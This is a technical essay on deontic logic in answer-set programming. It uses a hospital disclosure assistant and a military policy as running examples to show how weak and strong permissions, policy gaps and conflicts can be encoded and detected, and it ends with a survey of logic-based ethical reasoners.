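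Refuting a duty requires more than failing to prove it. If the only rule for a duty has that same duty as its condition, the reasoning is circular and the logic neither proves nor refutes the duty, so no weak permission follows. Computation time is still proportional to the size of the theory, counted in rules and occurrences of literals, because each step removes symbols that the algorithm never has to process again.

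A rule that has a permission as its condition applies only if that permission is strong, unless the programmer changes the definition. This is a useful safeguard, because Carl's weak permission cannot trigger a disclosure that requires a proved permission.

Weak permission has a weakness when norms conflict. Suppose Ben's record again contains both a consent and a refusal, and neither rule outranks the other. Each rule blocks the other, so the logic refutes both the permission and the prohibition. Telling Ben is therefore weakly permitted by definition. Governatori and colleagues accept this consequence in their example, in which one norm forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. When neither norm outranks the other, both entering and staying out are weakly permitted.

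Answer-set programming gives a different result. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, discusses a case based on the Sea Watch 3, a rescue ship that the Italian government banned from rescuing migrants in certain waters in 2019. Maritime law required the ship to assist a nearby vessel in distress, and the decree forbade it. If each duty applies unless the other does, the program has two answer sets:

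```
obl(assist)  :- not obl(-assist).
obl(-assist) :- not obl(assist).
```

In one answer set the ship must assist, so it has weak permission to assist. In the other it must not assist, so it has weak permission to refrain. Neither permission is in both sets, so neither is a cautious consequence. Governatori proves this for every program with such a conflict, and also proves that neither permission follows under the well-founded semantics.

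Drawing no conclusion from a conflict between two orders seems right for an assistant that should defer, because contradictory orders are a poor substitute for explicit permission. Governatori's example is the best argument against this approach. A ship with permission not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear of the rescue area. Whether those duties bind the captain depends on whether the conflict releases him from assisting, which a logic that draws no conclusion from the conflict cannot be used to settle. (An Italian tribunal later held that maritime law prevailed in this case.) Governatori and Rotolo propose a semantics for arguments in which weak permission does follow from such conflicts. A hospital could instead write a rule about what to do while a conflict is unresolved, without calling either action permitted.

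### Twelve literals for one action

Answer-set programming gained a small language for norms in 2023. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, add two new atoms for every ordinary atom p. `Op` means that p is obligatory and `Fp` that p is forbidden. Each of the three atoms can carry strong negation, and default negation can stand before any of the resulting six literals. If p stands for telling a relative the result, the twelve literals have these readings:

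| Literal | If the program derives it | With `not` in front |
|---|---|---|
| `p` | somebody told the relative | no evidence that anybody did |
| `-p` | nobody told the relative | no evidence that nobody did |
| `Op` | the assistant must tell | implicit permission not to tell |
| `-Op` | explicit permission not to tell | no evidence of that permission |
| `Fp` | the assistant must not tell | implicit permission to tell |
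| `-Fp` | explicit permission to tell | no evidence of that permission |

Ana and Carl differ in the last two rows. `-Fp` is true for Ana, while only `not Fp` is true for Carl. Cabalar and colleagues give the example of a newcomer who will build a fence around her cottage if it is permitted. A cautious newcomer uses the rule `fence :- -Ffence` and waits for a permission. An adventurous one uses `fence :- not Ffence`, starts to build, and abandons the plan when she learns of a local ban. The second rule works well if she learns of the ban before she has set the posts.

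The language also has a default permission, `-Fp :- not Fp`, and a default prohibition, `Fp :- not -Fp`. Applied to a chosen set of actions, these rules become the closed-world assumptions about norms that "anything not explicitly forbidden is permitted" and "anything not explicitly permitted is forbidden". The earlier hospital example used both, written with `permitted`, and under either one Carl's case no longer shows up as an open question.

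Standard deontic logic has an axiom, called D, that rules out `Op` and `Fp` together. Cabalar and colleagues weaken it to a constraint:

```
:- Op, Fp, not p, not -p.
```

A duty and a ban on the same action are inconsistent only while nothing is known about whether the action has taken place, because some duties arise from breaking others. Suppose a cottage must have no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Once the owner has built one, she must have a white fence, and therefore a fence, which the first norm still forbids. Axiom D would make this situation impossible to describe. Under the weaker constraint, the program has an answer set that includes the violated ban, which another rule can use to impose a fine.

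Before any disclosure, the constraint treats a dilemma as an error. If the patient has refused disclosure to Ben but a court has ordered the hospital to inform him, the program derives both `O` and `F` for telling Ben. With no disclosure on record, it has no answer set. As with contradictory records, the program then returns no verdicts for anyone, but the assistant cannot silently choose one norm over the other.

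This protection depends on leaving the action itself open. In an earlier talk, *A Preliminary Study on Deontic Answer Set Programming* (2022), the same three authors suggest rules for "respectful behaviour", under which an agent normally does what it must:

```
p  :- Op, not -p.
-p :- Fp, not p.
```

Their example is a murderer who both must and must not offer a witness a cigarette. The program has no answer set until these rules are added, and then it has two, one in which he offers the cigarette and one in which he does not. Both exist because each choice violates a norm and so satisfies the weakened axiom. The court order about Ben would likewise produce two answer sets, and an assistant that acted on the first would settle a legal dilemma by chance. The hospital should therefore test for dilemmas before it adds rules about what the assistant will do.

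Duties with alternatives raise another difficulty. In this logic, an obligation to do one thing or another is equivalent to an obligation to do the first or an obligation to do the second. Suppose the hospital requires the assistant to inform one of two sisters, Gita or Hana, whichever is easier to reach. The program gets one answer set with a duty to tell Gita and another with a duty to tell Hana. It would get the same two sets if the duty were owed to one particular sister and a clerk had lost her name. The answer sets therefore don't show whether the assistant may choose a sister or should ask which one to inform. Cabalar and colleagues accept this loss of expressiveness in exchange for a logic that translates easily into ordinary programs. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) point to a benefit in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*. In standard deontic logic,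 a duty to send a letter implies a duty to send it or burn it, which sounds like permission to burn it. Here the duty implies only that one must send it or one must burn it, which is harmless because one must send it.

### The hospital policy in deolingo

Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, describe a program that implements this logic on top of clingo, a widely used answer-set solver. It offers readable names for the literals, each marked with an ampersand. The hospital policy, with a rule for relatives like Ivo, becomes:

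```
&permitted{tell(R)} :- consented(R).
&forbidden{tell(R)} :- refused(R).
&optional{tell(R)}  :- discretion(R).
ask(R) :- relative(R), not &permitted{tell(R)}, not &forbidden{tell(R)}.

relative(ana).   relative(ben).   relative(carl).   relative(ivo).
consented(ana).  refused(ben).    discretion(ivo).
```

Deolingo translates such rules into ordinary ones before solving. In the notation of the 2023 paper, where `ob`, `fb` and `h` stand for obligatory, forbidden and "holds in fact", the rules amount to:

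```
-fb(tell(R)) :- consented(R).
fb(tell(R))  :- refused(R).
-fb(tell(R)) :- discretion(R).
-ob(tell(R)) :- discretion(R).
ask(R) :- relative(R), not -fb(tell(R)), not fb(tell(R)).
:- ob(P), fb(P), not h(P), not -h(P).
```

The only question in the answer set is `ask(carl)`. The program handles permission as the earlier hospital program did, with `-fb` in place of `permitted`. The new language adds the other half of the policy, so the note about Ivo has its own representation. `&optional` requires the program to derive both that telling is not obligatory and that it is not forbidden.

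A programmer who confused the two three-way divisions might write the last rule with different conditions:

```
ask(R) :- relative(R), not &obligatory{tell(R)}, not &forbidden{tell(R)}.
```

The assistant would then ask about Ana, Carl and Ivo. Two of the three questions would be pointless, and staff who receive many pointless questions tend to stop reading them.

In deolingo, `&permitted_implicitly{tell(R)}` stands for `not Fp`, so it tests for the absence of a ban and adds no permission. `&permitted_by_default{tell(R)}` can appear only as a conclusion, and it adds the explicit permission `-Fp` whenever no ban can be derived. If the hospital used the second for all relatives, Carl's permission would be the same literal as Ana's, and later rules could not distinguish the permission that came from a signed form from the one that came from silence.

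The information can be recovered outside the rules, because Deolingo can print explanations as derivation trees, using text that the programmer attaches to each rule. Ana's tree would lead back to her consent and Carl's to the default. A person who read both would see the difference, but the assistant acts on the literal and does not read the tree. The hospital can keep the difference available to the assistant by giving the default conclusion a separate name.

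When there is a dilemma, deolingo reports that the program is unsatisfiable, which is little help in a policy with hundreds of rules. Cabalar and Moar therefore provide a `--weak` option that turns the weakened axiom into a preference instead of a strict requirement. The solver then returns an answer set that names each action both obligatory and forbidden. For the court order about Ben, the hospital would see from that output which case needs a person's attention.

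### Norms as constraints

Gupta and colleagues object to adding predicates for obligation and prohibition. Instead, they map modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, onto the two negations. A negation next to a proposition becomes strong negation, and a negation next to a modal operator becomes default negation. "Necessarily p" is then `p`, "impossible" is `-p`, and "contingent", meaning neither necessary nor impossible, is `not p, not -p`. They also gloss the last combination as "unknown", so it represents both a contingent proposition and one about which the program has no information.

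For norms, they write constraints on the worlds in which an agent behaves acceptably. The first three rows of the table give their translations, along with the worlds that remain if the program may assume p, assume `-p`, or assume neither. The last two rows follow from applying the same method to Ivo and to Carl, with p standing for telling the man in question:

| Norm | Constraint | Worlds that remain |
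|---|---|---|
| p is obligatory | `:- not p.` | {p} |
| p is forbidden | `:- not -p.` | {-p} |
| p is permitted | `:- -p.` | {p}, {} |
| p and -p are both permitted | `:- -p.` and `:- p.` | {} |
| no norm about p | none | {p}, {-p}, {} |

The mapping does distinguish an explicitly optional action from one that no norm covers, but it wrongly makes the optional action more restricted. Permission to tell Ivo and permission not to tell him together exclude every world in which he was told and every world in which he definitely was not, leaving only the world with no information about him. All three remain possible for Carl, whom the patient never mentioned. Even with only a permission to tell Ana, if the assistant leaves it to a doctor and records `-tell(ana)`, the record violates the constraint that expresses that permission.

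The hospital could avoid this by writing no constraint for an optional action, in line with the standard definition of "optional" as neither obligatory nor forbidden, but Ivo and Carl would then be indistinguishable.

Using constraints is defensible if the purpose is to check compliance. An auditor wants to know whether a course of action broke a rule, and neither telling Ivo nor telling Carl breaks one. Gupta and colleagues also have a good reason to use constraints, because a duty should not imply that somebody performed it. If "Jones ought to go" becomes the rule `go :- not -go`, a program with no information about Jones concludes that he went. A constraint avoids this error because it only checks worlds, and it handles several old paradoxes of deontic logic without special machinery. But to decide when to ask, the assistant also needs to know whether a norm covers the case, and a world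 that satisfies a constraint doesn't show that the constraint exists.

There is nothing wrong with the formula `not p, not -p`, but its meaning depends on what p stands for. If p stands for telling Carl, the formula means that nothing establishes whether Carl is told. If p stands for permission to tell him, it means that nothing establishes whether telling him is allowed, which is the condition in the hospital's `ask` rule. Ivo satisfies the first version but not the second.

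### What `-permitted(a)` asserts

The strong negation in `-consented(ben)` is easy to understand, because the patient either consented or did not. `-permitted(tell(ben))` is harder, because a permission may not be the kind of thing that can be false. Gupta and colleagues quote Makinson's view that "it makes no sense to describe norms as true or as false". People can obey, break, issue or withdraw norms.

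Yet norms seem to support inferences. From "Do not give results to anyone whom the patient has refused" and "The patient has refused Ben", we seem able to infer "Do not give the result to Ben". Jørgen Jørgensen observed in 1937 that such conclusions are as inescapable as those of an ordinary syllogism. But if a valid inference must carry truth from premises to conclusion, this one cannot be valid, because two of its sentences are commands, which are neither true nor false. This conflict is known as Jørgensen's dilemma.

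A moral realist can reject the premise about truth. A command such as "do not tell Ben" has no truth value, but "it would be wrong to tell Ben" looks like an ordinary statement. People assert it, deny it, give evidence for it and put it after "if". On this view, `-permitted(tell(ben))` asserts a moral fact. An opponent will reply that the program derives the literal from `refused(ben)` by a rule that a committee wrote, and would do so even if the committee had made a moral mistake. The realist can accept this, since false premises can lead to a false conclusion in any subject. The literal would then be a moral claim only as reliable as the committee.

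Other writers keep the premise and look for something other than truth on which to base inferences. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, note that whether a norm has been observed or violated is a yes-or-no question, even if the norm itself, being a command, is neither true nor false. Gupta and colleagues rely on the same fact when they treat norms as constraints. Input/output logic, as Piazza and Sabatini describe it, treats a conditional obligation as an inference rule that leads from a situation to what one ought to do in it. The hospital's rules fit this description well, since one can apply "`-permitted(tell(R)) :- refused(R)`" without regarding it as true.

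A third reading treats the output as a report, so `-permitted(tell(ben))` means that the hospital's policy, applied to its records, forbids telling Ben. That is true or false whatever one thinks about norms, and an auditor with the policy and the records can check it. A critic may object that a report about a policy does not prescribe any action, yet the assistant withholds the result. The best reply is that the people at the hospital who adopted the policy and connected the program to the telephone took a position on what to do, so the program does not need one. This reading also avoids presenting a consistent policy as a correct one. A cruel policy can give a clear verdict in every case, so that the program never needs to request guidance.

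On the reporting view, `-permitted` must mean that the policy forbids the action, which is a stronger claim than that the policy does not permit it. It is false that the policy permits telling Carl, because nothing in the policy permits it. If that were enough for `-permitted(tell(carl))`, the program ought to derive it, and would no longer distinguish Carl's case from Ben's. "The policy permits" and "the policy forbids" are therefore two separate positive reports.

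### Not knowing, and nothing to know

The reporting view also changes the meaning of the third status. Someone who has read the hospital's whole policy and all its records is not ignorant of the policy, and knows that the policy and records settle nothing about Carl. Whether there is anything else to know depends on why the verdict is missing.

If a clerk lost the record of the patient's decision about Carl, the decision exists but the assistant does not know it. If the patient never decided, a realist may say there is still a moral fact about whether telling Carl would be wrong. Carl may need the news to arrange care, the patient has an interest in privacy, and these considerations have some weight even if nobody has compared them. People who discuss such a case usually argue as if one answer were better, and sometimes later conclude that they were wrong.

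Someone who thinks the matter is indeterminate can accept all of this and still deny that it yields a unique answer. The patient's wishes would normally settle the question, but he had none on this point, and the other considerations may be too evenly matched or too different in kind to settle it. Two conscientious nurses could then decide differently without either being mistaken. The realist's strongest reply is that we would also expect disagreement and difficulty if there were a fact that was hard to discover. The other side's strongest reply is that consent is something a patient gives, so if he never made a decision, there is none to discover.

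Neither default negation nor strong negation can distinguish ignorance from indeterminacy, since `not permitted(tell(carl))` and `not -permitted(tell(carl))` are true in both cases. Multiple answer sets cannot distinguish them either, because the solver performs the same computation for both. If the uncertainty is ignorance, each set describes a way things may actually be, and `K p` means that p holds in all of them. If it is indeterminacy, each set describes an acceptable way of settling the matter, and `K p` means that p holds however someone settles it.

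Whether a fact or a decision is missing affects whom the assistant should ask and what it should do with the answer. If a fact is missing, the assistant should ask someone who knows it, such as the clerk who took the form, and disagreement between two informants suggests that one is wrong. A missing decision has to come from someone entitled to make it. The patient can make it if he is well enough, and his answer creates a new norm. The program can distinguish the two cases only if the hospital records more information, such as a list of the relatives staff asked the patient about. If Carl is on that list, the patient may have given an answer about him that was lost, and the assistant can look for it.

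## Policies that leave an action unsettled, and how to detect them

The hospital found the gap in its policy because Carl telephoned. Policy authors would rather find such gaps before anyone relies on the policy, but they can hardly do so by reading hundreds of rules. In 2008 Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo published the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which lets a solver do part of this work. Daniela Inclezan and colleagues at Miami University in Ohio have since used it to find actions that a policy leaves unsettled and to trace each one to the rules responsible.

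### Rules, defaults and preferences

An AOPL policy accompanies a description of the agent's surroundings, which lists the properties that can change, the available actions and their effects. The policy itself consists of statements in forms like these, where `e` is a single action and `cond` is a list of conditions:

```
permitted(e)  if cond
-permitted(e) if cond
obl(e)        if cond
obl(-e)       if cond
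d: normally permitted(e)  if cond
d: normally -permitted(e) if cond
prefer(d1, d2)
```

`obl(e)` is a duty to perform the action, and `obl(-e)` is a duty to refrain from it. Either can be strongly negated, so `-obl(e)` means the agent has no duty to act. A statement with "normally" is a default, labeled `d`, which holds unless something overrides it. Duties can be defaults too. A statement without "normally" is strict and overrides any default that conflicts with it. The last line gives default d1 priority over default d2 whenever d1's condition holds.

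Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, sets out the translation into answer-set programming. A strict statement becomes an ordinary rule, and a default gets two extra conditions:

```
permitted(e) :- cond, not ab(d), not -permitted(e).
```

The atom `ab(d)`, for "abnormal", switches off the default `d`. The preference `prefer(d1, d2)` becomes `ab(d2) :- cond1`, where `cond1` is the condition of `d1`. The solver runs the translated policy together with a state, a complete list of what is true and false in one situation. Gelfond and Lobo call a policy consistent if this program has at least one answer set for every state, and categorical if it always has exactly one.

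### The colonel's mission

Their main example is military. An officer may not command a mission that he or she authorized, but a colonel may. Suppose that a colonel, c, has authorized mission m. If both rules are strict, the translation is:

```
-permitted(command(c,m)) :- authorized(c,m).
permitted(command(c,m))  :- colonel(c).
```

Both conditions are true, so the program derives a permission and a prohibition for the same action and has no answer set. As defaults labelled d1 and d2, the rules become:

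```
-permitted(command(c,m)) :- authorized(c,m), not ab(d1),
                            not permitted(command(c,m)).
permitted(command(c,m))  :- colonel(c), not ab(d2),
                            not -permitted(command(c,m)).
```

Each rule now applies only if the other does not, so the program has two answer sets, as it did for Carl under the two closed-world rules. Carl's tie arose because the hospital had no information about him, but this one arises because two of the policy's rules apply to the colonel.

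Adding `prefer(d2, d1)` gives the program the rule `ab(d1) :- colonel(c)`. Whatever we guess, the prohibition's condition `not ab(d1)` then fails, so only the permission remains.

| Encoding | Answer sets | May the colonel command? |
|---|---|---|
| two strict rules | none | no usable answer |
| two defaults | two | yes in one, no in the other |
| two defaults and a preference | one | yes |

Gelfond and Lobo encoded the rules as defaults because strict rules would contradict each other. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to the engineer encoding the policy, who may know less about the subject than the policy's authors, and that the practice does not scale to long and intricate policies. The objection is strongest for the preference, since it alone decides whether the colonel may command. Inclezan would prefer a program that shows the policy's authors the two sentences and the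 facts that make them conflict.

The encoding also broadens the colonel's exception. In English, the exception covers only missions that the colonel authorized, but the encoded rule has the single condition `colonel(c)`, so it permits a colonel to command any mission. Most readers would accept that change. However, a literal encoding would have left a colonel's command of a mission that somebody else authorized unsettled, and a policy author might have wanted to know about that gap.

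### Strong and weak compliance

AOPL grades events, an event being a state together with one or more actions that the agent performs at the same time. Inclezan reproduces the 2008 definitions, with their original numbers. For a set of actions a:

a is strongly compliant ⇔ for every e in a, the program entails `permitted(e)`

a is weakly compliant ⇔ for every e in a, the program does not entail `-permitted(e)`

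a is non-compliant ⇔ for every e in a, the program entails `-permitted(e)`

A program entails a literal if every answer set contains it. Weak compliance is therefore the same as implicit permission, and it covers both Ana, whom the patient named, and Carl, whom he never mentioned. Inclezan proves that every strongly compliant action is also weakly compliant. The proof requires a consistent policy, since a program with no answer set entails everything. Inclezan concludes that an agent choosing between plans needs to distinguish instead between actions the policy permits and actions it leaves unsettled.

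More troublingly, the definition of weak compliance also covers ambiguous actions. With two defaults and no preference between them, only one of the two answer sets forbids the colonel to command, so the program does not entail the prohibition and taking command is weakly compliant. Of the six statuses in the earlier table of K and M, only "forbidden in all" fails the test. A system that permits any weakly compliant action would therefore let the colonel take command, even though the policy supports the prohibition as strongly as the permission.

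Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, read "does not entail" more strictly, as "is in no answer set". They also replace the weakly compliant class with an underspecified class, for events in which no answer set contains a verdict on any of the actions. They point out that the colonel's case then fits none of their three categories. From that point they assume categorical policies, on the grounds that an ambiguous policy usually reflects a design flaw. Their reading is safer than calling the action weakly compliant, provided the system handles uncategorized actions sensibly.

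Actions performed together cause another difficulty. Suppose Ana and Ben join the same conference call and the assistant reads out the test result. Telling Ana is permitted because the patient consented to it, but telling Ben is forbidden. The event is therefore neither strongly nor weakly compliant. It is not non-compliant either, because the definition requires every action in the event to be forbidden. An assistant that blocks only non-compliant events would read the result to both of them, whereas one that requires weak compliance would not.

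The word "every" in the last definition causes this gap. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) uses the same wording, as do Inclezan, Harders and Tummala in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, who again cite the 2008 definitions by number. They describe an agent that can reach a room by several routes, and remark that under these definitions nothing can be said about a route that mixes a forbidden step with steps of other grades. But Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, adapted the same definitions so that a set of actions is non-compliant if any of them is forbidden. Tummala (2023), in *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, also counts actions as non-compliant if they break one or more policies.

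| Actions in the event | Gelfond and Lobo, as Inclezan gives them | Meyer and Inclezan | Tummala and Inclezan |
|---|---|---|---|
| one permitted | strongly and weakly compliant | strongly compliant | strongly compliant |
| one unmentioned | weakly compliant | weakly compliant | underspecified |
| one ambiguous | weakly compliant | weakly compliant | no category |
| one permitted, one unmentioned | weakly compliant | weakly compliant | no category |
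| one permitted, one forbidden | no category | non-compliant | no category |

For the conference call, "any" is clearly the better word, because Ana's consent does not excuse the disclosure to Ben. None of the columns has a separate category for the ambiguous action.

### Finding the gaps

Inclezan's method for policy authors treats the rules themselves as data. Each rule gets a label, and the program stores facts about it, including the sentence it came from:

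```
rule(d1).   type(d1, defeasible).
head(d1, -permitted(command(c,m))).
mbr(b(d1), authorized(c,m)).
text(d1, "An officer may not command a mission they authorized.").
```

Here `head` gives the rule's conclusion and `mbr` gives one of its conditions. A few general rules determine which policy rules apply in the given state and record each verdict inside the predicate `holds`. For a consistent policy, the answer sets correspond one to one with those of the direct translation.

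This version handles contradictions better because the solver treats `holds(permitted(e))` and `holds(-permitted(e))` as unrelated atoms. The program now has an answer set even when the colonel's two strict rules conflict, and a further rule can report that both applied. The same technique would report the contradictory entries about Ben without removing the verdicts on Ana and Carl.

The analysis looks for three faults in what a policy implies about an action in a given state:

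| Fault | When it occurs | What the author gets |
|---|---|---|
| inconsistent | the rules derive both a permission and a prohibition together | the two sentences and the facts that triggered them |
| ambiguous | some answer sets permit the action and the rest forbid it | the two competing defaults |
| underspecified | no answer set contains a verdict | a notice that no rule covers the action, or the conditions that failed |

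To detect underspecification, Inclezan adds two constraints to the translated policy:

```
:- permitted(e).
:- -permitted(e).
```

The constraints rule out every answer set that contains a verdict on e. If an answer set remains, the action is underspecified. For example, if a captain did not authorize mission m, the officers' rule does not apply, and the colonels' rule does not apply because the captain is not a colonel. The program still has an answer set, and the report lists both rules with the condition that failed in each. For an action that appears in no authorization rule, such as cancelling the mission, the report would state only that no such rule exists.

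A third rule in the military example is that an observer may never authorize a mission. No other rule concerns authorizing, so the policy does not permit anybody to authorize one. For a colonel, the report would show that the observers' rule does not apply because the colonel is not an observer. An author who reads this could notice that the policy still needs a rule about who may authorize missions.

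The test is weaker than the definition it implements, because it succeeds if at least one answer set lacks a verdict on the action, while the definition requires all of them to lack one. Inclezan avoids this difference by assuming that no rule has a permission or a duty among its conditions. The state then determines which conditions hold, so either every answer set contains a verdict on the action or none does. The assumption also excludes the mixed statuses of Emil and Fay, for whom some answer sets contained a verdict and others did not.

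Real policies make one permission depend on another. Suppose an aide may enter the command post if the colonel may command the mission, and the two defaults about the colonel are still tied. One answer set permits the aide to enter and the other contains nothing about it. The constraints remove the first and leave the second, so the test classifies the action as underspecified although an answer set permits it. Inclezan notes that such mixed cases arise without the assumption and leaves the more general policies to future work. A test based on brave consequences works for these policies too. If a policy is consistent, an action is underspecified when neither its permission nor its prohibition is a brave consequence.

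The explanations also do not cover circular preferences. Suppose two editors of the military policy each add a preference, one for the officers' rule and one for the colonels' rule. Under the translation, each default then disables the other. The colonel's case becomes underspecified even though a rule exists and all its conditions hold, so neither kind of explanation applies. A policy author would need a separate check to detect this.

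A policy can pass the tests for consistency and categoricity and still leave much unsettled. A policy with no rules has exactly one answer set in every state, but it neither permits nor forbids anything. The original hospital policy is also categorical, as long as no relative's record contains both a consent and a refusal, but it does not settle Carl's case. Policy authors who aim only for a single answer set will therefore find ties like the colonel's but miss gaps like Carl's.

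### Duties that lack a permission

Inclezan adds a fourth rule to the military example, under which an officer must command a mission when a superior orders it. A captain who authorized the mission and then receives such an order is both obliged and forbidden to command it. The program has an answer set containing both `obl(command(c,m))` and `-permitted(command(c,m))`, because AOPL treats obligations and permissions as separate predicates with no built-in connection. Taking command is non-compliant with the authorization rules, and refusing is non-compliant with the obligation.

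This is a modality conflict, a clash between rules about what an agent may do and rules about what it must do. The term also covers clashes between two authorizations. *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*, by Craven, Lobo and colleagues, gives the example of a policy that lets a patient's primary carer read the patient's record and denies access to nurses in training. The rules conflict if a trainee can be a primary carer. If the medical system never assigns trainees to that role, the conflict cannot arise. To discover this, one must analyse the policy together with a model of the system. Inclezan's analysis accounts for such restrictions by considering only physically possible states.

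For conflicts between duties and authorizations, Inclezan ranks three combinations by how urgently an author should reconsider them:

| Urgency | Duty | Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | to perform the action | forbidden |
| 2 | to refrain from it | permitted |
| 3 | to perform it | underspecified |

The ranking makes sense if one asks whether the agent can comply. In the first row, the agent breaks a rule whatever it does. In the second, it can comply by refraining, since it does not have to use a permission. In the third, it can act without violating any prohibition.

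The third combination still matters in a system that is supposed to defer. Suppose the hospital requires the assistant to inform the next of kin when a patient moves to intensive care, and Carl is the next of kin. The assistant has a duty to tell him but no verdict on whether it may. If, when writing this duty, the hospital considered patients who never named anyone, the duty is good evidence that it meant to permit the disclosure. But the hospital may have assumed that the patient's consent would always be on file, in which case a person should decide whether to tell Carl.

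The ranking assumes that each action is permitted, forbidden or underspecified. If a superior orders the colonel to command while the two defaults are tied, one answer set contains no conflict and the other contains a conflict of the highest urgency. An author who inspects only the first answer set would miss the conflict.

Meyer and Inclezan handle conflicts by adding constraints that make a policy inconsistent if it both requires and forbids an action, or both permits an action and requires the agent to refrain. They also rewrite the defaults so that a contrary duty counts as an exception. If an action is normally permitted but a strict rule requires the agent to refrain, the permission no longer applies, so there is no contradiction. The constraints don't make the policy inconsistent in Carl's case, because a duty to tell him contradicts only an explicit prohibition.

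Tummala and Inclezan mention another option, adding rules that make `-permitted(e)` and `obl(-e)` equivalent. The captain then has both a duty not to command, derived from the prohibition, and a duty to command, from the superior's order. The solver still finds no contradiction, because `obl(-e)` is not the strong negation of `obl(e)`. Inclezan calls a policy that entails both obligations a "conflicting obligation policy" and classes it as a separate fault because no behaviour can comply with it.

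### Missing norms and missing facts

The main limit of the analysis is that it requires a complete state. In Carl's case, the solver needs a truth value for whether the patient consented to telling Carl and for whether the patient refused. The hospital's records contain neither fact, so somebody has to enter both as false, which applies the closed-world assumption to consents and refusals. The analysis then classifies telling Carl as underspecified because neither condition holds.

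That report is correct if the patient never made a decision about Carl. If a clerk lost the form, the report is the same, and a hospital that followed it would write a new rule when it should be looking for the form. In the scholarship example, the analysis can find the gap that affects David, whose data are complete and whom no rule covers, but it cannot identify Brit's problem, because a file without her grades is not a complete state.

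Leaving the facts out instead of entering them as false does not help. The rule that explains underspecification tests for a failed condition L with default negation, `not holds(L)`, so the report would still state that the consent does not hold. For positive conditions, a programmer could separate the two:

```
fails(R,L)   :- mbr(b(R),L), holds(-L).
missing(R,L) :- mbr(b(R),L), not holds(L), not holds(-L).
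```

With both facts about Carl left out, the program would report them as missing and the hospital would know to look for them.

Another method is to run the analysis once for each way of filling in the missing facts. For Carl there are three, leaving aside a record that contains both entries: the patient consented, refused, or did neither. The policy permits telling Carl in the first case, forbids it in the second and leaves it unsettled in the third. The answer depends on facts the hospital can try to find out. David's file has no missing facts, so his case stays underspecified and only a new norm or a decision by the committee can settle it.

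The completeness requirement is easy to meet while drafting a policy, because policy authors can stipulate every detail of an imagined state. It is harder to meet when Carl is on the telephone and the assistant has only the records it was given. Inclezan leaves incomplete states to future work, and Inclezan and colleagues also assume complete knowledge of the initial state when they compare plans. Without that assumption, an agent needs a plan that works in every situation compatible with what it knows. Finding one is harder than ordinary planning, and the number of cases to check can double with each missing fact.

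## What existing ethical agents do with an unsettled action

Inclezan's analysis finds unsettled actions while people are still drafting a policy. An agent that is already running has to do something with the ones they missed. Its designers have usually settled this by writing one of two conditions into the rule that selects an action:

```
do(A) :- option(A), not forbidden(A).
do(A) :- option(A), permitted(A).
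```

An ethical agent can have a rule to perform unsettled actions or a rule to leave them undone. Most published ethical reasoners use some version of the first rule. Neither rule makes the agent ask anyone what to do.

### Permissible unless shown to be wrong

A murderer asks where your friend is hiding. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, wrote three programs that decide whether to lie to him. The first follows Aristotle, whom Ganascia reads as recommending the least unjust of the available actions. An action can be unjust if its worst consequence is worse than that of some alternative. The rule for acting is:

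```
act(P,G,A) :- person(P), goal(P,G), action(A), solve_goal(P,G,A),
              not unjust(A).
```

The program also has a predicate `just`, but this rule does not use it. If nobody has ranked an action's consequences, the program derives neither `just` nor `unjust` for it, and the action passes.

Ties produce ambiguous actions. In Ganascia's first set of values, lying is worse than anything it is not known to be better than. The same holds for murder, so each is worse than the other. Half of the answer sets then contain telling the murderer the truth, which leads to the friend's death, and half contain lying. Ganascia concedes that the framework offers no way to choose, and breaks the tie by adding the fact that a lie is better than a murder. A person therefore settles the ambiguous case, but only while writing the program. If the program has to act before someone adds that fact, it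 has no rule for reporting the tie.

The second program, based on Kant, does use strong negation, in rules with alternatives such as "the speaker adopts the maxim of lying, or strongly does not". Like the earlier rule "permitted or -permitted", these rules put a verdict in every answer set, so strong negation leaves no question undecided. The program then rejects any maxim that would leave nobody to trust if everyone adopted it, so the speaker must tell the truth.

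In the third program, based on Benjamin Constant's reply to Kant, Ganascia replaced `not unjust(A)` with the condition that some principle supports the action. The agent then does not take an action that no principle supports. However, the principle of honesty covers every listener whom the program does not prove undeserving, so the agent tells a stranger the truth by default.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, encoded the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, an action with both good and bad effects is permissible if the act itself is good or indifferent, the bad effect is neither intended nor a means to the good one, and the good effect is at least as weighty. An event is undesirable if it violates a right and desirable if it secures one. A third rule covers everything else:

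```
indifferent(E) :- not desirable(E), not undesirable(E).
```

These two conditions have the same form as those in the hospital's `ask` rule, which produced a question when neither a permission nor a prohibition could be derived. Here the conditions help the action pass, because the doctrine allows indifferent acts. The remaining tests check for desirable and undesirable effects, so an action also passes them if nobody has assigned values to its effects. The program also treats every unstated fact about the situation as false.

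The researchers applied the program to the trolley problem, in which a runaway train is about to kill five workmen. The agent can throw a switch, which diverts the train towards one person, or push an onlooker into its path. The program must choose exactly one of these actions, and it rejects any it concludes is impermissible. It accepts throwing the switch but rejects pushing the onlooker, because the onlooker's death would be the means of saving the five. The agent cannot choose to do nothing or ask for help. If the numbers of people on the two tracks are reversed, both actions become impermissible and the program has no answer set. An operator could treat that result as a request for help, but a contradiction in the code would produce the same result.

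### Eight theories and no third verdict

In Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, the default is explicit. The framework evaluates actions under eight theories of right action, including act utilitarianism, a code of conduct and a principle of Kant's. Each theory has its own rules for what is impermissible, followed by a rule of the form:

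```
per(theory,A) :- act(A), not imp(theory,A).
```

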